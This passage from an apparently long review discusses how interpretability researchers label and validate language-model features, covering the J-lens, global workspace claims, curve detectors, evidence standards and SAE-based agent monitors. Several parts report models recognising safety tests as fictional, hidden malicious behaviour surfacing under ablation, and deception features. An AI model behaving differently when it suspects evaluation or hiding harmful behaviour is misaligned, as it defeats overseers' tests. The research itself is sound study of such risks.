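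Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something close to this in Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They calculate how a small change in a layer's activation vector h would change the model's final internal state, both at the current token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

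J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The method multiplies an activation vector by J and then converts the result to token scores, as in vocabulary projection. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output. Averaging over prompts gives little weight to effects that occur in only one unusual context. Unlike vocabulary projection alone, the method accounts for the layers between the activation and the output.

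During safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared on these lists, which show what the model is ready to say, not necessarily what it writes. The researchers interpret the words as recognition that the model is being evaluated. They also found that ablating these representations could bring out otherwise hidden malicious behaviour.

Each J-lens label is a single token, so "aware of being tested" is the researchers' interpretation of words like "fictional". This interpretation is sensible, because they knew the scenarios were tests, but the same words also fit "this is made up". A model could treat a story about a blackmailed executive as fiction without representing that anyone is testing it.

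Three kinds of prompt would help to separate the two labels: a request for a short story, which is fiction but not a test; a realistic test; and a real request that sounds implausible. If the "fictional" feature is active on the story request and the implausible request but not on the realistic test, it tracks how invented the text seems. That plainer label might be enough for an engineer who wants to know what the model would do if it took the scenario as real, but an engineer who uses the feature to detect whether a model knows it is being tested would miss the realistic tests.

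### The global workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues also gave a whole set of representations a psychological label, "global workspace". The term comes from a theory in neuroscience which holds that the brain has many specialized processes that work separately. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared space that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain's unnoticed adjustments to posture with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

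The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. They tested whether it has five properties that people associate with conscious access:

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Have the model think of an item such as a sport, then swap its direction for another's | The new item was among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
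| The model can change them on request | Tell the model to think about citrus fruit while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" was the top word in several layers |
| It uses them in reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 questions |
| Many processes can read them | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, with similar swaps for other subjects | The answers followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials |
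| Routine tasks don't need them | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | The model called the passage French but continued it in Spanish |

The last experiment illustrates the difference between a representation responding to something and the model using that representation. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often whether the model was naming the language or continuing the passage. The swap changed the model's output only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. For instance, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language.

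The researchers point out that the first result is less surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. They also split a separately measured representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the outside part was swapped.

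The claim about routine tasks could become circular. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and suggest that this could be the definition of an automatic task in a language model. No experiment could then find an automatic task that needs the J-space. To test the claim, someone would have to decide which tasks are automatic before checking which ones need the J-space, perhaps by asking psychologists which ones people do without deliberate thought.

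"A shared store of words that later layers can read" would describe all five results without mentioning consciousness. But the theory led the researchers to experiments the plainer label might not have suggested. One prediction of the theory is that an ambiguous input should settle abruptly on one interpretation when it enters the workspace. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions and tracked the activations through the layers. In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The researchers measured this without using the J-lens, so the lens's assumptions can't have produced the switch.

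The researchers don't claim that the model has the full architecture the theory describes. In the brain, the workspace depends on signals looping back and on specialized processors competing for entry. A language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers, and the researchers found no clearly separate processors in it. They also take no position on subjective experience.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with a member of the Anthropic team, during which Anthropic's report changed partly in response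 to their questions. People who know a theory well can see which of its predictions nobody has tested yet. An independent explainer, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, concludes that the work doesn't demonstrate that Claude has subjective experiences or that it lacks them.

### Whose experience the model describes

Gurnee and colleagues also asked three Claude models to narrate their streams of consciousness, and ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of middle layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style with much less language about experience. As a control, the researchers made other edits of the same size, which had little effect. A similar control would be useful for the deception features.

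The ablated directions seem to support descriptions of experience in general, whether the subject is the model or someone else. When the researchers asked the models to describe what another person was experiencing, such as someone waiting by the phone for news they dread, the ablation made those descriptions more like event logs too. The change in the models' own narrations may therefore not mean that the ablation removed whatever they were reporting on, even though "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the places checked in the unedited narrations, and "conscious" at 7%.

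Berg and colleagues could run the same comparison by asking Llama whether a robot in a story is conscious, with the deception features suppressed and then amplified. If suppression also made Llama more likely to call the robot conscious, the features would affect how it talks about consciousness in general, and its claims about itself would be weak evidence that it had been hiding anything.

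## When to name a feature and how much evidence each claim needs

Most researchers give a feature a descriptive label when they start testing it, but they could refer to it by a number until the tests are finished. The choice affects which features people find, which tests they think of and what readers conclude from the results.

### Naming early

Researchers can use a feature's label to decide what to test. When a feature has only a number, such as 18,203, nobody knows which new passages would be informative. With the label "requests for a refund", a researcher can check whether the feature is active on a polite complaint that asks for money back and inactive on a shop's refund policy.

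Labels also make large dictionaries searchable, and quick labels are much cheaper than tested ones. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated, quick labels for all 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,800. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which tests and revises each label, would cost $13 million to $58 million for the same features. It makes sense to label everything cheaply and then test the labels of the few features that someone wants to use.

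The main weakness of this approach is that a search can miss relevant features. A researcher who finds a wrongly labelled feature will probably notice the mistake while testing it. But if ten features respond to fraud and the labels of four mention only banking, a search for "fraud" will find at most six, and the results won't show that the others exist. Running the model on examples of fraud and listing the active features would probably find them without using labels.

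### Naming late

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics". Programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which implied that the programs already did what the programmers hoped. He recommended a neutral name such as G0034, so that the programmer would have to show that G0034 did something that deserved to be called understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself. Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), a glossary entry, credits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with reviving the phrase in 2025 and 2026.

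A feature's label usually has better support than the name UNDERSTAND did, since someone has at least looked at what activates the feature. But McDermott's exercise also works well on interpretability papers. Berg and colleagues found that Llama claimed to be conscious far more often when they suppressed a group of features than when they amplified them. If the features had only numbers instead of labels that mention deception, the result would still be striking, but nobody would take it as a sign that the model was hiding its experience.

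The "addition" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does better. Even if it were identified only by an index, someone who saw the steered model add two numbers when it should have multiplied them could guess what the feature did.

Early labels can also narrow the search for counterexamples, as when an agent tests the label "coffee" on passages about coffee and tea but never tries "coffin". A neutral name won't fix this by itself, because anyone who has read the top-activating examples already has a label in mind. It would help more if someone who has seen neither the label nor the examples looked for text that activates the feature. To measure the effect of labels, researchers could give one group a label and another only a number, then compare how many people in each find a meaning that the label leaves out.

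### Curve detectors

The name "curve detector", given early to some neurons in the image model InceptionV1, held up well. Chris Olah noticed in 2018 that several neurons seemed to respond to curves, each at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) say that they understood the basics at first glance, but they spent months testing them. They studied ten neurons in one layer and examined one, 3b:379, in the most detail.

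"Curve Detectors" makes four claims about the neurons it studies. Each neuron fires because of the curve itself, not something that tends to accompany curves. Each responds to many kinds of curve. None has an important second function. Together, the neurons cover every orientation.

| Evidence | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Images that a computer optimized to activate the neuron | Always curves, even when the researchers pushed for variety | The neuron responds about equally to several unrelated things |
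| Photographs from the whole range of activations | Clear curves at the top, flawed curves lower down, mostly straight lines or no arcs near zero | The neuron does something different when it is weakly active |
| Attribution, which traces an activation back to parts of the photograph | Curved edges were responsible | The neuron detects clocks, which are common among its top images |
| Responses at different orientations | Each neuron had a preferred angle, and another took over as its response faded | The neurons are unrelated to one another |
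| Drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, with little effect from changes such as colour | The neuron depends on texture, colour or scenery |
| Drawn angles, gradually rounded into curves | Rounder shapes produced stronger responses | The neuron responds to any shape at the right angle |

These tests are convincing together because they have different weaknesses, and a wrong label would have to pass all of them. Optimized images are unnatural, photographs of curves often contain clocks, and drawings look little like photographs.

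The weakest part of the study is a labelling exercise. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups, such as "curve" and "unrelated", without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 3b:379. His groups matched the activations fairly well, but he had not put many of the activating images in the "curve" group. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of these, and the researchers concluded that he had missed them. They say the neuron seems to be a superhuman curve detector in such cases.

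They may be right, but this reasoning can defend almost any label, because whenever the neuron's activity doesn't match the person's classification, the researchers can say the person made a mistake. A second labeller who didn't know the hypothesis would have been a useful check. The researchers also weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of its activity, and images that Cammarata had put in the other groups accounted for the remaining 45%.

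When Cammarata and colleagues say they have established causality, they mean that curves cause the neurons to fire. They don't show what later layers do with the signal. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up, explains how the neurons work. The researchers read the detection algorithm from the network's weights and used it to build artificial neurons by hand, which responded to drawn curves much as the original neurons do. This strongly supports their account of how the network detects curves, but it doesn't show how the network uses them to classify a photograph.

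The claim about orientations needed correcting. The 2020 study had reported gaps in the angles that the neurons covered, and suggested that neurons with two preferred angles helped to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps. The name "curve detector" was right for the individual neurons, but they did not make up the whole family.

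Cammarata and colleagues also describe a neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, that is harder to name. It looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so "tilted circle" is a better label. The researchers use this neuron to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be, but the choice isn't entirely a matter of taste, because only "tilted circle" explains the two extra angles.

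Other plausible names have turned out to be wrong. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes InceptionV1 neurons that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. They often respond at the edges of objects, so "boundary detector" would be a natural label, but they also respond where there is no boundary. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that earlier work had called object detectors. These units missed many of the objects and responded to many other things, so Gale and colleagues concluded that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

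Curves are also unusually easy to test. A researcher can draw one at any angle and radius and change one property while keeping the rest the same, but can't vary deception as precisely.

### Prediction and control without names

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the field should prioritize reliable prediction and control of a model's output over interpreting its internal representations. On this view, a feature's meaning matters little if people can get the results they need without knowing it.

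There is some evidence that control doesn't require interpretable features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of methods for making Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports a gap between how interpretable SAEs are and how useful they are for steering, across several model sizes and SAE designs.

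But even someone who cares only about prediction has a use for accurate labels, because a prediction may fail in situations where no one has tested it. Suppose an engineer finds a feature that responds to words like "illegal" and "weapon" and predicts nearly every refusal by a chat model. The feature will stop predicting refusals when users make the same requests in innocent language. With an accurate label, the engineer could have anticipated this. Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument about methods that researchers judge only by success on a stand-in task. They think causal inference can help specify when that success should carry over to new conditions.

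### Whether meaning is more than prediction

Interpretive scholars would object that meaning involves more than prediction. Munk and colleagues' network predicted Facebook reactions about as well as trained ethnographers did, but its predictions didn't explain what a "haha" meant to the person who chose it. In a standard example from philosophy, if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" apply to the same animals but mean different things. As feature labels, both phrases would predict the same activations on a collection of animal photographs.

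A researcher could try to distinguish these labels by giving a language model a story about an imaginary animal that has a heart but no kidneys. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, one of them magnetized. They can be told apart only with a magnet. But if two labels implied the same predictions about every possible input and every effect of changing the feature, nothing about the feature would make one correct and the other wrong. The better label would be the one that readers found more helpful.

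Researchers still need interpretation to decide which differences are worth testing. A feature labelled "urgent requests" might instead respond to threats. The distinction matters a lot to someone monitoring a model for blackmail, but the label could still get a high score if most of the test passages were ordinary emails. Researchers have to understand why a threat is different from a deadline before they think of testing the two separately.

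The dispute is related to an older one about what a science should aim for. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband's distinction between nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, and idiographic research, which describes particular cases in detail. Geertz's cockfight essay is idiographic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability to become more nomothetic. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. This criticism would apply even if every feature label were accurate.

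### Computation that may have no feature

Early and late naming both assume that there is a feature to name, but some of what a network does may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through how it behaves as a whole, even if no part of it stands for that thing. For example, a chess program might nearly always castle early because its search through thousands of positions tends to favour castling, even though it has no internal unit for "castle early". A researcher who looked for that unit would find nothing, and could wrongly conclude that the program had no such habit.

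Researchers may not be able to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous, because the model might deceive people through a combination of ordinary steps, without having a "deception" feature.

Other parts of a computation may have their own units, but those units may be hard to name from the passages that activate them. For example, a unit might count how many times the network has repeated an internal step, and the passages that activate it most strongly might have nothing obvious in common. Researchers would then have to understand the computation before they could name the unit.

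Nobody knows how much of a network's computation is like this. Researchers have found many features that correspond to recognizable things, and the argument gives no reason to doubt those. But it means that a complete set of accurate labels could still leave out something important.

### What recent proposals require

Several recent proposals set out what researchers should show before they make a claim about a feature. Researchers can still label a feature early, because the proposals' conditions apply to later claims about it.

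Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim separately. For descriptions and mechanisms, their grades are roughly as follows:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the feature | Selected activating examples | Correct predictions about new text, both active and inactive | Hard negatives, counterexamples and tests that separate the feature from similar ones |
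| Role in a mechanism | Features that are active together, or changes in behaviour without good controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Inputs that differ in one aspect of meaning, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other routes |

A label written from top-activating examples therefore starts with weak support, and a good detection score raises this to moderate.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer a set of questions instead of grades. They ask how much a result depends on how researchers measured it and whether a feature is the right unit to study. They also ask whether the network uses the information, what job the feature does, how different jobs fit together, and what stays the same under other conditions. Researchers can ask these questions in any order and return to them later.

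Hu and colleagues use an example from zebra finches to show why a feature's job is hard to identify. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently damaged, the bird later recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions, which makes the silenced region look more essential than it is. Ablating a feature could mislead researchers in the same way. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an edit should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

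Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that neither accurate predictions nor successful edits can establish precisely what a feature means. They argue that this requires knowing what would have happened on a particular prompt if the feature had been different. For example, if the model answered a harmful request, researchers would need to know what change would have made it refuse.

They consider most claims of this kind unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is presumably because, although researchers can rerun the same prompt with any edit they like, it is hard to know that an edit changed only one concept.

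Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, researchers who have tested a feature only on contracts should say that it may respond to legal topics or to formal English.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the identification assumptions that researchers leave unstated. These are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to establish a causal claim. For example, someone who patches a feature usually assumes that the edit doesn't activate a pathway the model wasn't using.

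Lin and Liu propose that a paper say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test each one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. They adapted the idea from economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions.

They first audited ten papers, including the Anthropic studies by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, though three did so in part. In five papers, the researchers treated a validation score, such as a measure of how well a feature fits one concept, as support for a causal claim without explaining why it was enough, and in three more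 they did so in part. The other two papers, which clearly separated validation scores from causal claims, were both about how such methods fail.

Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and had one person code them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. For a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no sections on assumptions. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that used validation scores in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Even the lower count included all six SAE papers.

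The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen assumptions stated in the body of a paper. They also agreed only 57% of the time about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. In their main text, Lin and Liu wrongly say that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2 rather than a one-layer model. The audit does show that some of the field's best-known papers lack statements of their assumptions. The case for including these statements doesn't depend on the counts, since readers can't judge a causal argument without knowing what it assumes.

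### Explanations that are hard to vary

Suppose several labels have passed the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by qualities that tend to indicate truth, which they call explanatory virtues. The ones they consider most important are simplicity, success on new observations and being hard to vary. Their score for the last of these is:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data under explanation E, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score.

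Suppose a feature labeled "bridges" is also active on ten passages about dental bridges. If the label implies a probability of 1/64 for each of those activations, each one lowers the score by log₂ 64 = 6 bits, or 60 bits in total. Adding ", including dental bridges" makes the label 26 characters longer. If each character subtracts one bit and the new label predicts all ten activations, the score rises by 60 − 26 = 34 bits. If every activation was on the word itself, "the word 'bridge'" is better still, because it makes the same predictions and is shorter. Adding ", and a bakery in Leeds" to cover a single stray activation would instead lower the score by 17 bits, because it recovers 6 bits but adds 23 characters.

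This is a good way to stop people from defending a label by adding more and more exceptions. But it also favours short labels such as "plural nouns", which can fit many features, unless the data include passages that activate only neighbouring features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that sparse autoencoder (SAE) explanations may not be hard to vary, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary or allowing more active features without a clear reason. Some features also have little effect on the model's output, so their activations can change without worsening the explanation's fit to the model's behaviour.

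### Where the proposals disagree

Under all the proposals, a few selected examples are not enough evidence, and a change in output doesn't by itself reveal a mechanism. The proposals differ on what an intervention can show. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues would let researchers claim only that the edit has this effect on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues' wording is safer, because readers are likely to forget that the evidence for a mechanism was only moderate.

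Researchers also differ on whether describing the inputs that activate a feature is worthwhile. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a legitimate claim with its own standards, and Lin and Liu's rules don't apply to papers that make no causal claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to trace a causal chain inside the model, which "active on French text" does not do. Such a description can still be true and useful, so their requirement is mostly a reason not to call it a mechanism.

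Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether there is a single correct explanation to find. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's own structure contains a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's, which is a stronger requirement than producing the same outputs. Joshi and colleagues claim only that evidence can narrow the possibilities.

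When two labels pass every test, researchers who believe there is a single correct label have a reason to keep looking, or to prefer the simpler one for now. Joshi and colleagues' approach suggests publishing both. That seems better for a database, because a second label takes almost no effort to add and readers can see from it that the question is open.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether usefulness is evidence of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat success on practical tasks as a form of success on new observations, and therefore as a sign that an explanation is true. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for control even if the explanation of its mechanism is wrong.

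### One label at three strengths

Suppose a bank's AI assistant has a tool for making payments, and one of its features has the label "requests to send money". The evidence this label needs depends on how people use it:

| Use | What researchers could write | Evidence they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Search tag | "Untested: requests to send money" | Top-activating examples and the name of the dataset |
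| Description of inputs | "Active when a user asks to send money" | Correct predictions on new text, including close negatives and weak activations |
| Claim about mechanism | "The assistant uses this feature to decide whether to make a payment" | Ablation on real requests, matched controls, tests for other routes and stated assumptions |

The label can be wrong without doing much harm as a search tag, as long as it stays marked "untested." The danger is that someone will copy it into a monitoring dashboard without the warning.

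Before using "payment requests" to describe the inputs that activate a feature, researchers have to test whether it responds to the requests or just to the usual vocabulary of payments. A news article about bank transfers has the vocabulary but no request. "Could you get £50 to my sister by Friday?" is a request without words like "send", "pay" or "transfer". If the feature is active on the article and inactive on the question, "payment vocabulary" would be a better label. Researchers should also compare the feature with others that have similar labels, in case the description fits one of those better.

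A claim about mechanism needs evidence from an AI agent's own decisions, which is easy to confuse with evidence about a monitor. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built monitors that read SAE features just before an agent acts and predict whether it needs a tool. A language model labeled some of the features from their top-activating examples so that people could inspect the features behind a warning. Monitors that read the agent's raw activations predicted better but didn't provide features to inspect.

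Tatsat and Shater then set the most important features to zero and ran the monitors again. A changed prediction shows that the monitor depends on those features, but not that the agent does, because the agent ran without any edits. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this, and say that a claim about the agent's decisions would require changing the features while the agent generates its actions.

Researchers would have to ablate the payment feature while the assistant handles real requests, then compare the fall in payments with the effect of an equally large edit to an unrelated feature. An engineer needs this experiment before switching the feature off to prevent unauthorized payments, because the assistant might still make them by another route. Using the feature only to flag transactions for human review doesn't require the experiment, since the flag just has to be right often enough.
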